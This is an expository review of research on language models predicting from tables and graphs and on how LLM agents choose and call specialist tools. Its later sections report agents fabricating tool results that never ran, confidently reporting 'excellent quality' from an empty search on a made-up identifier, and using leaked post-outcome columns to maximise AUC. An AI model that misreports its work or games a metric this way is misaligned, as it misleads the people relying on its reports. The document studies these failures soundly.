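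A graph neural network is designed so that its prediction about a whole graph does not depend on how the nodes are numbered. If A is the matrix showing which nodes are linked, and P is a permutation matrix that renumbers them, the network f satisfies f(PAPᵀ) = f(A). But a model that receives data in its native format can still compute the wrong answer. *Lost in Serialization* (Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues, 2025) notes that the most common graph neural networks can fail to count cycles, even though they receive the complete graph.

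### The same graph in different words

Some of the clearest evidence that format affects accuracy comes from research on graphs. In *Talk like a Graph*, Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2023) wrote the same random graphs in nine ways and asked a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, a Google model from 2022, simple questions about them. One format gave each link as a pair of node numbers, such as (0, 1). Another listed the neighbours of each node in turn.

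Asked which nodes were linked to a given node, PaLM was right 19.8 per cent of the time when the text listed links as pairs of nodes, and 53.8 per cent when it grouped each node's neighbours together. Accuracy fell to 4.0 per cent when the text described the links as friendships between people with English first names. The largest gap between formats was 61.8 points, from 13.4 to 75.2 per cent, when PaLM had to count a node's links using a prompt that included worked examples and an instruction to construct the graph first.

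The pairs and the grouped lists both include every link, and a short program could convert either into the other, so Rezaee's conclusion that the formats must differ in how much of the graph they preserve does not follow. Fatemi and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that grouping puts the relevant facts close together. With pairs, the model has to search the whole list. PaLM also got at most 0.5 per cent of answers correct when asked which nodes had no link to a given node. A reader can work out the answer from the listed links, but no sentence states it directly. Both results suggest that PaLM received the information but failed to compute with it.

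Newer models depend less on format. Herbst and colleagues tested six open models on 49 graph problems, with 100 graphs for each. The largest, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 88 per cent whether the graph appeared as a plain list of links, as JSON or as code for the NetworkX library. It did worse only with code for a different library, PyG. If the first three formats had lost much of the graph, no model could have scored so highly with all of them. On a single GPU, however, gpt-oss-120b took about 32 seconds per request, while the 7-billion-parameter models took about one second.

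Special training did not reliably make smaller models robust. G1, a version of Qwen fine-tuned on graph problems, varied more across the four formats than the original Qwen. The standard deviation of its accuracy on each problem averaged about 10 percentage points, compared with 6 for Qwen and 3.5 for gpt-oss-120b. G1 also appears to have learned a shortcut. In one problem, the model had to divide the nodes into two groups, and the nodes in each correct group were always numbered consecutively, such as 1 to 8 and 9 to 15. G1's accuracy dropped after the researchers renumbered the nodes.

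### What would settle the question

A good experiment would separate the information that the text loses from the information that the language model fails to use. If R_L is the language model's actual error when it reads the text, its total shortfall has two parts:

R_L − R_X = (R_T − R_X) + (R_L − R_T)

The first bracket is the loss from serialisation, and the second is the loss from the language model not making the best use of the text. Comparing a language model with a specialist does not show how large either loss is.

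Researchers can test whether the text lost information by converting it back into a table and giving that table to the specialist model. If the model's accuracy does not fall, the text kept everything the specialist could use. Any advantage the specialist still has over the language model must then come from how each model uses the data.

For the second part, Rezaee proposes artificial tasks whose generating process is known, which would also let researchers calculate R_X. A language model and a specialist designed for the task's structure would receive the same information and the same number of examples. Researchers would then increase the complexity c of the structure and measure the gap between the two models' errors:

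Δ(c) = L_general(c) − L_specialized(c)

A gap that grew steadily with complexity would support building structure into the model, while a flat or irregular gap would count against it. Repeating the test with larger language models would show whether the specialist's advantage shrinks with scale, which Rezaee found no study had measured. Researchers could also test the compute ability directly by reordering the input in ways that should not affect the prediction and recording the largest change that results.

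*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* reports that a language model's accuracy fell as the number of columns in a table grew, even when the columns together contained roughly the same information.

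## Can a language model learn from a table it can read?

A language model that has a complete table in its text still has to find the pattern in it. Marta Garnelo and Wojciech Czarnecki tested that step on its own in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, published in August 2026. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model at the start of that year, labelled and unlabelled rows as CSV files. Claude had to predict all the missing labels in a single reply, without tools or code. The column headings were numbers instead of names, so Claude could not draw on general knowledge, such as what makes customers cancel.

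The main tests used nine real tables and two artificial ones, with 150 to 690 rows and 4 to 60 columns. For each table, the researchers ran 25 tests with different splits, always labelling about 80 per cent of the rows. They ran eight simple methods on the same splits, including nearest neighbours, logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees. To compare tables of different difficulty, they rescaled each accuracy a:

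score = (a − a_majority) / (a_best − a_majority)

Here a_majority is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, and a_best is the accuracy of the best simple method on the original table. Claude averaged 0.42, which is less than halfway from a_majority to a_best.

### Five possible causes

Garnelo and Czarnecki tested five explanations for this poor result by changing one feature of the task at a time.

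| Possible cause | What the researchers changed | Claude's result |
|---|---|---|
| The classes overlap | They moved one class away from the other in five steps | The score rose slowly, to only about 0.4 with the classes fully apart |
| CSV hides the columns | They added the correct answer as an extra column | Claude copied it almost perfectly, even among 60 other columns |
| The numbers are too long | They rounded values to 1, 4 or 8 decimal places | No change |
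| One reply must label too many rows | They sent the unlabelled rows all together, in halves or in quarters | 0.42, 0.41 and 0.41 |
| The table has too many columns | They mixed the columns into smaller or larger sets | The score fell as the number of columns grew |

The researchers moved every row of one class along the line through the centres of two classes. The positions ranged from centres that coincided to a clear gap between the classes. All eight simple methods succeeded once the gap appeared. As the classes moved apart, Claude's score rose only about a quarter as fast as logistic regression's, so noisy or overlapping data cannot be the main problem.

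When the table included an extra column with the answer, Claude could follow that column down a long CSV file. But copying one column is much easier than combining thirty, so this test rules out only the simplest objection to the format. The results for rounding and smaller batches are also limited, because Claude was already doing badly on most of these tables, and removing a minor obstacle may not help when a major one remains. Long numbers might still reduce accuracy somewhat on narrow tables, where Claude does better.

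### Changing the number of columns

Real tables with few columns differ from wide ones in many other ways, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of width. The researchers used random projections instead, which change the number of columns in the same table. If x is a row of D numbers and R is a grid of random weights with D rows and k columns, the new row is

x′ = xR

Each of the k new columns is a weighted sum of all the old ones. For example, with weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5, the phone company's fifth customer (30 months, $60, 4 support calls) would have a value of 0.2 × 30 + 0.7 × 60 + 0.5 × 4 = 50 in one new column. Every customer gets the same weights, so customers who were similar before usually stay similar.

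The researchers projected each of the 11 tables to 1, 2, 4, 8 and more columns, up to its original number. A projection to very few columns discards information, so a good method should improve with more columns. All eight simple methods improved or stayed level, but Claude's score fell by about 0.009 for each added column. With 16 or more columns, Claude did no better on most tables than guessing the most common class.

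The same test on 20 artificial tasks gives cleaner evidence, because the added columns contained no new information. Each task began as points on a flat surface, described by two numbers, with classes arranged in shapes such as rings, stripes or spirals. The researchers expanded the two columns to 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, making each new column a mixture of the original two numbers. The simple methods again held steady or improved, while Claude's accuracy dropped quickly.

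Earlier models had the same weakness. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 artificial yes/no problems with 20 labelled examples. With two columns, both models roughly matched logistic regression and a rule that copies the label of the nearest example. With more columns, the language models' performance dropped faster than that of either simple method. More examples helped GPT-4, but with eight columns it needed 200 to match the nearest-example rule, and logistic regression was still better.

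Prompt length may explain part of the effect, along with the number of columns, because a wider table makes a longer prompt. Claude could find one column in a long prompt but might still struggle to combine numbers spread across thousands of tokens. Testing a table with few columns and many more rows would help separate the two effects. Random mixtures may also be harder for Claude than ordinary columns, since a simple rule such as "more than two support calls" no longer applies to any single column.

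### What the predictions resemble

To find out how Claude makes predictions, Garnelo and Czarnecki compared its answers with those of 252 versions of standard methods. On the two-column tasks, Claude received 60 labelled points and labelled a grid of 400 others. The researchers repeated this ten times with the grid points in different orders and took the most common label for each point.

A Gaussian process, a method that gives nearby points similar predictions, matched Claude most closely, agreeing with it on 91.6 per cent of the grid. Copying the label of the single nearest point agreed on 91.0 per cent. The methods closest to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, also relied on distance. When the table had two columns, both language models behaved as if they were labelling each new point from its neighbours.

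On the main tables, no method's predictions matched Claude's more than 64.8 per cent of the time. The researchers then replaced more of each method's answers with the most common class as tables got wider, but this raised agreement by at most 0.64 percentage points. They concluded that Claude's behaviour on wide tables does not match any standard method, even one degraded by noise.

The 64.8 per cent agreement is low mostly because Claude was often wrong. Its accuracy on these tables was about 64 per cent, so a classifier that was always right would have agreed with it about as often as the best match did. The main tables also used single answers, whereas the two-column comparison used a vote over ten, which removes much of the randomness in Claude's output.

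Claude's explanations were not much help either. In a separate test on the 20 two-column tasks, the researchers asked Claude for predictions and the rule behind them, then plotted the rule. The predictions and the rule both fitted the true pattern in six tasks. In four, the predictions largely fitted but the rule did not, and in the other ten neither fitted. If the phone company asked a language model why a customer was likely to leave, the model could give a sensible rule that did not produce its prediction.

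### When the model already knows the answers

The researchers started with 19 tables and kept 11 as the main set. They dropped four because none of the simple methods beat guessing, and another four because Claude seemed to have learned the answers during training.

A memorisation probe removes every row of one class from the labelled examples and then has the model label those rows. For the iris dataset, which describes 150 flowers of three species, Claude would receive labelled examples of two species and then label flowers of the third. A method that learns only from the examples cannot give a label it has never received, so it scores zero, as all eight simple methods did. Claude recovered nearly all the missing labels for iris and a breast cancer dataset, and many of those for datasets on wine and banknotes.

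Memorization is the most likely explanation, since these datasets appear in many tutorials. But a good guess could produce the same result. If the examples are labelled 0 and 2 and the new rows look unlike any of them, a model might infer that the missing label is 1. So excluding the four datasets may have removed some tables that Claude could handle. Two of the four, iris and banknotes, have only four columns, and Claude should do best on tables with few columns.

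Bordt and colleagues tested memory more directly by giving a model several consecutive rows from a dataset's CSV file and asking for the next row word for word. They also removed a distinctive value, such as a name or a measurement with many decimals, and asked the model to restore it. Nobody can work out such details from the rest of the table. GPT-4 reproduced randomly chosen rows from four of six popular datasets, including iris and Titanic, a list of the ship's passengers. The researchers found no sign of memorised rows in five datasets that were not freely available before 2022.

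They then measured how much memory raised accuracy by giving the models each dataset in four formats. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy with 20 labelled examples.

| Dataset | Original | Digits slightly changed | Columns reworded | No names, rescaled numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic (memorised) | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Iris (memorised) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| US incomes, 2022 (new) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
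| Intensive care (new) | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

Changing a few digits barely alters the prediction problem, but it makes memorised rows harder to recognise. This change lowered GPT-4's score by 14 points on Titanic but did not lower it on the new datasets. GPT-4 beat logistic regression on three of the five memorised datasets in their original form, on one when the columns were reworded, and on none of the five new datasets.

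The last column of the table measures how much the model relies on general knowledge rather than memorised rows. Without the names and natural scales, the model can't apply that knowledge, and its accuracy on the new income data fell by 20 points. General knowledge is legitimate and useful, and the earlier argument from column names relies on it. Memorised rows are no use to a company whose customer records have never been on the internet.

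A language model's forecasts can also look misleadingly accurate for periods its training data covers. Bordt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the next day's value of the NASDAQ stock index from the previous 20 days. GPT-4's typical error was 0.07 per cent for 2020, which its training data covered, and 1.30 per cent for 2022. Repeating the previous day's value gave a smaller error for 2022, 1.20 per cent.

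Language models have partly memorised many common test datasets. *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree* (2024) used the same memory tests on 13 public datasets, and at least one leading model had partly memorised 62 per cent of them. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) argues that recitation tests are too coarse, because a model that fails to recite a dataset may still have trained on it. It instead uses multiple-choice questions about altered versions of each dataset.

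### Tabula-8B and its reanalysis

Contamination also affects the best-known claim that a language model can learn to predict from tables in general. Josh Gardner, Juan Perdomo and Ludwig Schmidt introduced Tabula-8B in *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling* (2024). They further trained Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on about 4 million tables from the web. They reported that, given a handful of labelled rows, Tabula-8B beat XGBoost and TabPFN by 5 to 15 percentage points on 329 test datasets.

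In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) re-examined 165 of those datasets. They first compared Tabula-8B with always guessing the most common class. On one stroke dataset, Tabula-8B was 94.9 per cent accurate, the same as guessing that no patient had had a stroke. It failed to beat this baseline on 65 of the 165 datasets. Its median advantage was 2.5 points on yes/no questions and slightly negative on questions with several categories.

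Most of its success came from a third type of question, where the model must say which quarter of the range a number falls into. The median advantage on these questions was 32.6 points. Many of them involved share prices, and the input often included an adjusted closing price almost identical to the closing price the model had to classify.

The researchers also searched the training tables for the test data and found contamination in eight of the ten datasets on which Tabula-8B did best. One, on women's employment, appeared in full, with all 753 rows and their answers. In another, the task was to predict the weekday of an exercise session from its date. A search for duplicate rows would have missed the contamination there, because none of the dataset's rows appeared in the training data. But 844 rows in unrelated tables, such as records of transit delays in Toronto, paired one of the test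 dates with its weekday.

Finally, Gorla and Puduppully fine-tuned the same Llama model on general instructions that included no tables. On 119 datasets with yes/no or category answers, this version averaged 58.6 per cent accuracy, against 63.5 per cent for Tabula-8B and 47.7 per cent for the original Llama. They emphasise that the instruction-tuned model reached 92.2 per cent of Tabula-8B's accuracy. That figure overstates the benefit of general instructions, because always guessing the most common class would have averaged about 57 per cent, which is 90 per cent of Tabula-8B's accuracy. Tabula-8B scored 6.5 points above guessing, and the instruction-tuned model scored 1.6 points above it. Training on tables appears to have helped a little, even after the researchers removed five contaminated datasets.

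For the questions about quarters of a range, the instruction-tuned model received 10,000 practice examples from other datasets. It then beat guessing by 6.7 points on 14 non-financial datasets, compared with 6.5 points for Tabula-8B. Tabula-8B kept a large lead only on the 12 financial datasets, where contamination was likely. But the practice examples came from real tables, so they may have taught the model more than the answer format.

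The reanalysis did not rerun XGBoost or TabPFN, so it does not show which model would perform best in a fair comparison, but it removes most of the reason for thinking that Tabula-8B had learned a general skill. Rezaee reached a similar conclusion across many kinds of data. When researchers directly tested cases where language models appeared to match specialist models, the apparent match came from contamination, extra information given to the language model, or computation outside it.

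### The same eight rows for both methods

Language models usually receive only a small part of a large table, so it matters who picks the rows. If software finds the most similar past customers and a language model then predicts well, the search may deserve the credit. Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vote*, separated the two. For each new row in 19 public datasets, software retrieved the eight most similar labelled rows. A language model received those eight rows as text, with the column names and a description of the task. A simple rule took a vote among the same eight rows, counting closer ones more heavily:

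votes for class c = sum of 1/d over the retrieved rows with label c

Here d is the distance between the new row and a retrieved one.

With all the training rows available for retrieval, the vote had an average accuracy of 85.5 per cent. Gemma3-27B, the best of four open language models, averaged 85.3 per cent, well within the margin of error. The other three trailed the vote by 1.9 to 3.5 points. Increasing the rows available for retrieval from 16 to the full training set raised the vote's accuracy by almost 13 points and Gemma3-27B's by about the same amount. Having more rows to retrieve from therefore affected accuracy far more than whether a vote or a language model made the prediction.

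The results behind these averages varied with how many of the eight labels agreed. If seven of the phone company's eight customers most similar to the new one stayed and one cancelled, the vote predicts that the new customer will stay, and it is usually right. When between five and seven of the eight labels agreed, all four language models did worse than the vote, by as much as 9.9 points, because they went against the majority too often. When all eight agreed, the two methods were almost equal.

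Three of the four language models beat the vote when the most common label had only four of the eight rows, with Gemma3-27B ahead by 3.6 points. An even split gives the vote little basis for choosing a label, but details of the individual rows may still favour one. Gemma3-27B's lead grew to 8.1 points when the eight rows were also unusually close to the new one. When the rows were unusually distant, all four models did worse than the vote.

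Choosing examples with a more balanced mix of labels did not reproduce this advantage. When Wang and colleagues picked eight rows with more even labels from the nearest 32, accuracy fell by 7.5 points for one model and 10.6 for another. Mixed labels helped only when they came from the most similar customers.

Wang and colleagues tested fairly small models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and made them answer with a single token and no reasoning. Stronger models might do better on the undecided cases. But voting among neighbours is also a fairly weak baseline, and the experiment did not include TabPFN or boosted trees, which might resolve the same cases more accurately because they can use the whole table.

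### Anonymised numbers without examples

*PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) instead tests how well a language model can predict from numbers when it has no labelled rows. It uses launches from Product Hunt, a website where people vote on new products. The task is to predict which companies will raise a Series A round, usually their first large investment from venture capital firms, within 18 months. Only 0.78 per cent of the companies raise one in that time.

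Three of Google's Gemini models received 11 facts about each launch, such as the product category, the number of votes and the size of the team. The researchers rounded the numbers and removed names and descriptions so the models could not recall a famous company. They scored the models by average precision, which is high when the companies that raised money appear near the top of a ranked list.

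| Method | Labelled training rows | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Best combination of trained models | 47,071 | 0.126 |
| Logistic regression | 47,071 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | none | 0.034 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | none | 0.023 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | none | 0.022 |
| Random order | none | 0.008 |

The Gemini models ranked companies about three to four times better than chance, so general knowledge about start-ups helped even without company names. Gemini 3 Flash was especially good at the top of its list, where 6 of its first 50 picks raised money, compared with 5 for logistic regression, though a difference of one company means little. Logistic regression ranked companies better further down the list.

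The gap between Gemini and the best trained combination is much less certain than it looks in the table. Ihlamur and colleagues chose that combination from 144 experiments on the same 6,753 launches, of which only 53 led to funding. On fresh data its score fell to 0.037. They did not report Gemini scores on the fresh data. The trained models also had 61 features rather than 11, and thousands of examples. PHBench is therefore evidence that knowledge can partly replace labelled data, but it provides little evidence about whether a language model can learn from a table it can read.

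### Training and longer reasoning

Poor results from general models do not mean that the language-model design cannot learn from tables. In *MachineLearningLM*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3 million artificial prediction tasks, much as developers train a tabular foundation model. The training tables had 5 to 50 columns and up to 1,024 labelled rows, all written as text. To save tokens, the software converted each number to an integer from 0 to 999.

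The trained model then predicted on real tables without column names. Its accuracy kept rising as labelled rows increased from 8 to 1,024. With up to 512 rows, it came within about 2 per cent of a random forest on average. It beat GPT-5-mini, a general model, by roughly 15 per cent with many labelled rows. It also kept most of its general abilities, scoring about 75 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

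This result suggests that general models are weak at predicting from tables largely because of what they are trained on. Developers could add tabular prediction tasks to the training, and the next generation of models might then behave quite differently. The result does not show that text is the better format, because a random forest performs well below the best tabular foundation models.

Longer reasoning might also help, since a model could in principle calculate distances or test rules step by step. Garnelo and Czarnecki allowed Claude up to 16,000 output tokens but cut off each request after 60 seconds, which leaves little time for such calculations. In *TopBench* (2026), which tests predictions that a table does not state directly, another reasoning model, Qwen3-Thinking, got stuck in repetitive loops in more than half of cases when it worked from text. Its scores improved when it could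 run code. The loops may be a fault of this model rather than of long reasoning in general.

No one appears to have published a replication of Garnelo and Czarnecki's main tests on a newer model. They tested wide tables only on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger models, and they tested Qwen only on the two-column tasks. All the tables were small. Garnelo and Czarnecki also have an interest in the result. Garnelo works for Fundamental Technologies, which sells tabular models, and the paper recommends purpose-built models and cites one, Nexus, that she and Czarnecki developed. But they published their prompt, settings and data generators, and earlier results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 support the same conclusion.

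### A test on current models

The experiments cost about $940 in input tokens, so repeating them on several current models would be affordable. The most useful part to repeat is the expansion of two-column tasks to 64 columns, because it changes the width of the table without changing the information. Researchers could rule out memorisation by generating new tasks for each run. They should run each model twice, once with a short answer and once with a large allowance for reasoning, with code execution switched off both times.

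Experiments would also need to separate the effect of the number of columns from the effect of prompt length. One version could add columns while keeping the rows fixed, and another could add rows to a narrow table until its text was equally long. If accuracy fell only in the wide version, the model would be having trouble combining columns, but if it fell in both, prompt length would be the better explanation. TabPFN should receive the same rows, so that the comparison includes the best available specialist models as well as older methods.

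A further test could measure how much of a language model's accuracy comes from prior knowledge and how much from the labelled rows, by using private company data and showing the model each table with and without its real column names. If a current model kept its accuracy at 64 columns and continued to improve with more rows, as TabPFN does, the main reasons to delegate small tables would be cost and convenience.

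## Does the language model know when and what to call?

When an employee of the phone company asks which customers are likely to leave, the language model has to decide whether to call a specialist model, which one to call, what arguments to pass and which data to use, and it can get any of these decisions wrong.

| Decision | Possible error | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to call | It glances at 20 sample rows and guesses | A fluent answer, with no call in the log |
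| Which model | It has Chronos forecast monthly cancellations | One figure per month instead of one per customer |
| Which arguments | It names `downgraded` as the target instead of `cancelled` | A probability for each customer |
| Which data | It includes `final_bill_date`, which staff fill in only after a cancellation | A probability for each customer |

An engineer can see from the log that the language model didn't make a call, and an employee who wanted a list of customers will notice if they get a monthly forecast instead. A wrong target or a leaked column is much harder to spot because the result has the expected form. A tabular model can predict any column from the others. The program can check that `downgraded` exists and contains yes/no values, but it can't determine from the file which column the employee meant.

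Testing the predictions may not help either. If `downgraded` is predictable, the model will score well on held-out customers even though it answers the wrong question. The final bill date leaks the answer, as does the support call in which a customer cancels. A model trained with that date would get an almost perfect test score but predict that nearly every current customer will stay. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026) calls a task a "silent failure" if it ends without an error message but with a wrong or incomplete output.

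### Calling a tool too often

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, gave 16 language models school maths problems, first without tools and then with an optional Python interpreter. A problem counted as easy for a model if the model solved it in at least four of eight attempts without the tool.

The six leading commercial and open models averaged 0.53 calls on easy problems and 0.58 on hard ones, so difficulty barely affected how often they used the tool. With the tool, their accuracy rose from 16 to 46 per cent on hard problems but fell from 93 to 86 per cent on easy ones. Part of both changes is probably a statistical artefact. The same eight attempts were used to classify the problems and to measure accuracy without tools, so some problems were classed as easy or hard by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain a drop as large as Gemini 3 Pro's, from 98 to 86 per cent.

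In another test, where none of the available tools suited the request, the leading models correctly made no call 80.2 per cent of the time and open models 62.5 per cent. This test follows BFCL, a standard tool-use benchmark that differs from real collections of tools. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found that 68.8 per cent of BFCL's entries exactly repeat another tool's name and description, compared with 0.4 per cent of tools on randomly chosen MCP servers.

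Training explains some of the overuse. Zeng and colleagues express the ideal decision as an inequality. A model should call a tool only if

P(correct | call) − P(correct | no call) > (λ/R) × (cost of calling − cost of not calling)

Here R is the reward for a correct answer and λ is the weight given to the penalty for a call. Reinforcement learning often rewards only correct answers, which sets λ to zero, so even a tiny expected gain justifies a call. During such training, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem. A reward penalty of 0.05 per call reduced the trained model's tool use by about two-thirds and its accuracy by about one percentage point.

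### The gap between knowing and acting

A problem that is easy for one model may be too hard for another, so Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, defined the need for a tool separately for each model. They posed every question ten times without tools and counted a model as needing a tool for that question if it got any attempt wrong. They then offered four small open models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions.

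The models made the wrong choice on 26.5 to 54.0 per cent of the arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8 per cent of the factual questions. Their errors on arithmetic went in different directions:

| Model | Called without needing to | Needed to call but did not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0% | 39.0% |

On factual questions, Qwen3-8B skipped necessary tool calls more often than it made unnecessary ones. A general instruction to use tools less would therefore fix some errors and cause others.

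To find the source of these errors, the researchers trained a probe, a simple linear classifier applied to the model's internal vectors before the model starts to answer. The probe could often detect whether the model needed a tool, though less well for factual questions than for arithmetic. A second probe predicted whether the model would make a call. At the point where the model chooses its first token, the two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns in the vectors, though the patterns should be similar if need determined the decision. In most of the model's wrong choices, the first probe had correctly identified whether a tool was needed.

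"Knowing" overstates this, because a trained probe can extract information that the model never uses. Still, when software used the probe to force or block calls, Qwen3-8B's rate of wrong choices fell from 41.6 to 9.4 per cent on new arithmetic problems and from 30.5 to 19.9 per cent on factual questions.

Changing the prompt works less well. Sun, Liu and colleagues tested six open models on 18 kinds of task in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026). Telling a model that tools were expensive also suppressed calls it needed. For Qwen3-4B, each call avoided on a hard task reduced accuracy about 2.5 times as much as one avoided on an easy task. Asking Llama-3.3-70B to reason first lowered its accuracy from 83 to 48 per cent, because it described calls without making them. The researchers then used a probe to choose a sentence, such as "I need to use a tool for this question", and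 automatically inserted it at the start of the model's reply. This cut calls by 38 per cent and accuracy by only 1.7 per cent.

Larger models show a similar gap. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks. Some tasks required outside tools, for example to get live data. Others, such as translation, required none, and the rest were a mixture. Each model first listed the tools a task required, then did the task with tools available. The score for each step was the overlap between the model's tools X and the required tools T:

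J(X, T) = |X ∩ T| / |X ∪ T|

When a task requires no tools, the score is 1 if the model names or uses none and 0 otherwise.

| Model | Tools required: used the right ones | None required: said so | None required: used none |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81 | 94 | 59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94 | 68 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84 | 14 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97 | 33 | 17 |

The scores are averages out of 100. GPT-5 recognised 94 per cent of the tasks that required no tool, but avoided using one in only 59 per cent of them. In both families, the newer model was better at using required tools but worse at avoiding unnecessary ones.

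That second trend is uncertain, because the same tasks were classed as needing a tool for every model. GPT-5 completed 61 per cent of the tasks that supposedly required no tool, and GPT-5.5 completed 87 per cent, so some of the newer model's extra calls may have helped. GPT-5 also produced the reference solutions, which may favour it.

Most of the tools in these experiments were calculators, code interpreters, search engines and ordinary online services rather than predictive models. This matters because a working calculator is always right, while a specialist model only improves the chance of being right. Nobody can predict every cancellation, so under Cheng and colleagues' rule a language model would almost always "need" TabPFN, even for a table on which TabPFN did no better than the language model. A fairer rule for predictions compares the expected error with and without the call. The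 need may also be harder to detect, because a table gives few obvious signs of how much a specialist would help, whereas long numbers make a hard sum look hard.

### Choosing among tools

Eywa's planner picks a specialist model automatically, but most research on choosing tools involves other kinds of program. *Set-Valued Routing for Language-Model Agent Systems* (Bala and Shah, 2026) studies routing among 12 agents, which come closer to the phone company's case. Five fetch data, four analyse it and three present it. One of the analysis agents makes forecasts, but none fills in a missing column of a table. Bala and Shah took 3,000 requests from real chat logs, each matched to one to three agents, and scored several routers by F1, which penalises both missing and unnecessary agents.

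A small text model fine-tuned on 2,400 of the requests scored 89.6, and a simpler trained classifier scored 71.8. GPT-4o, which received descriptions of the agents but no examples, scored 41.5. The comparison favours the trained routers because they learned from answers produced by the same wording-based rules that Bala and Shah used to produce the reference answers. The result mainly shows that a router has to be taught the company's conventions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

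The phone company might connect several tools that do the same job, such as the servers for TabPFN, TabICL and KumoRFM, which can all predict missing values. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) cites evidence that language models favor some tools over equivalent ones, and that editing a tool's description can increase its use more than tenfold. Since providers write their own descriptions, the language model may choose the server with the best description over the most accurate one. The phone company could avoid this by testing all three on past customers and connecting only the most accurate.

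### Invented tools and made-up arguments

A language model may also call a tool that does not exist, such as `predict_churn`. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, tried to provoke such errors in ten models with misleading requests, using two interfaces. In one, the provider's software steered each model towards the listed tools and their declared arguments. In the other, the model read a description of the tools and wrote its call freely as JSON.

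In 600 requests through each interface, the models called tools that did not exist 34 times when writing freely and 3 times with the restricted format. Larger models were not reliably better. Mistral-Large-3, with 675 billion parameters, made an invalid call in 55 per cent of the free-form requests, compared with 45 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter model from the same company. Claude Opus 4.8 made no invalid calls in the restricted format, but it made no call for 70 per cent of those requests.

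Error rates should be lower in ordinary use than in a test designed to cause errors, but they are not negligible. *StateMirror* (2026) reports at least one hallucinated tool call in 43.9 per cent of 4,398 coding-agent runs. Such calls appeared in 32.3 per cent of successful runs and 46.6 per cent of failed ones, so some runs succeeded despite them.

Made-up arguments can be harder to notice than made-up tools. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory assistant built on Qwen3-32B. When a user asked about faults at a bonding station, the assistant searched for BOND-1, a station that did not exist. The search returned no rows, and the assistant reported that quality was excellent. It also accepted the empty result too readily, but a valid identifier would have prevented the error. In a follow-up test of 72 calls with free-text arguments, the model made up 43 per cent of the identifiers.

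A language model may report a result from a tool that never ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested 13 models and found this in 0 to 42.5 per cent of their wrong runs. This happened partly because models often wrote a call and a final answer in the same output, and the surrounding software accepted the answer before running the tool. At the phone company, an employee could receive a probability of 0.65 this way without TabPFN having received the table. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61 per cent of runs with this software, but in 93.5 per cent when it used its built-in format for calls.

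### Using data from after the outcome

Even current models can choose the wrong data. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents build models to predict which hospital patients would die. The artificial patient records included columns whose values are unknown at admission, such as length of stay.

When told only to maximise AUC, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used at least one column containing information from after admission in all ten runs. When also told to predict at admission and use no later information, neither did so in any of ten runs. These models can apply the rule, but they did not infer it from the task. Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the columns with and without the instruction, though in a smaller chat test. Among older models, DeepSeek V3 used later information in nine of ten runs even with the instruction, and GPT-4o did in four.

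A simple program with no language model made the same mistake when it repeatedly added whichever column most improved the AUC, so trying to maximise AUC is enough to cause it. The mistake is hard to notice from AUC alone. On 430,731 real hospital admissions, the leaked columns raised AUC by only 0.07, although they raised average precision by 0.38.

These agents trained their own models instead of calling a specialist, but an orchestrator that uploads a file to TabPFN must also choose which columns to include. Passing the file by reference may make the error more likely, because TabPFN receives every column unless the orchestrator removes it. The employee's question, "Who is likely to leave?", does not give a date either. A safer request would be "Using only what we knew on 1 March, who was likely to leave by 1 April?"

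### Checks before the specialist runs

Developers can prevent some errors with a strict argument schema, which lists the values a call may contain. The phone company's tool might accept only two targets and require a date:

```
"target":     {"enum": ["cancelled", "downgraded"]},
"as_of_date": {"type": "string", "format": "date"}
```

Software that enforces this schema would reject a made-up column, but it could not determine which of the two real columns the employee wanted. Iyer found a similar limit with a program that checks each call before it runs. By design, the program rejects any tool that is not on the list and any argument that breaks the schema. But when Iyer generated 400 calls that paired one tool with another tool's arguments, 61 passed because the arguments also fit the schema of the tool being called. A call that named `downgraded` would always pass. A simple safeguard is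 to show the employee a sentence built from the arguments, such as "Predicting which customers will downgrade", before the specialist runs.

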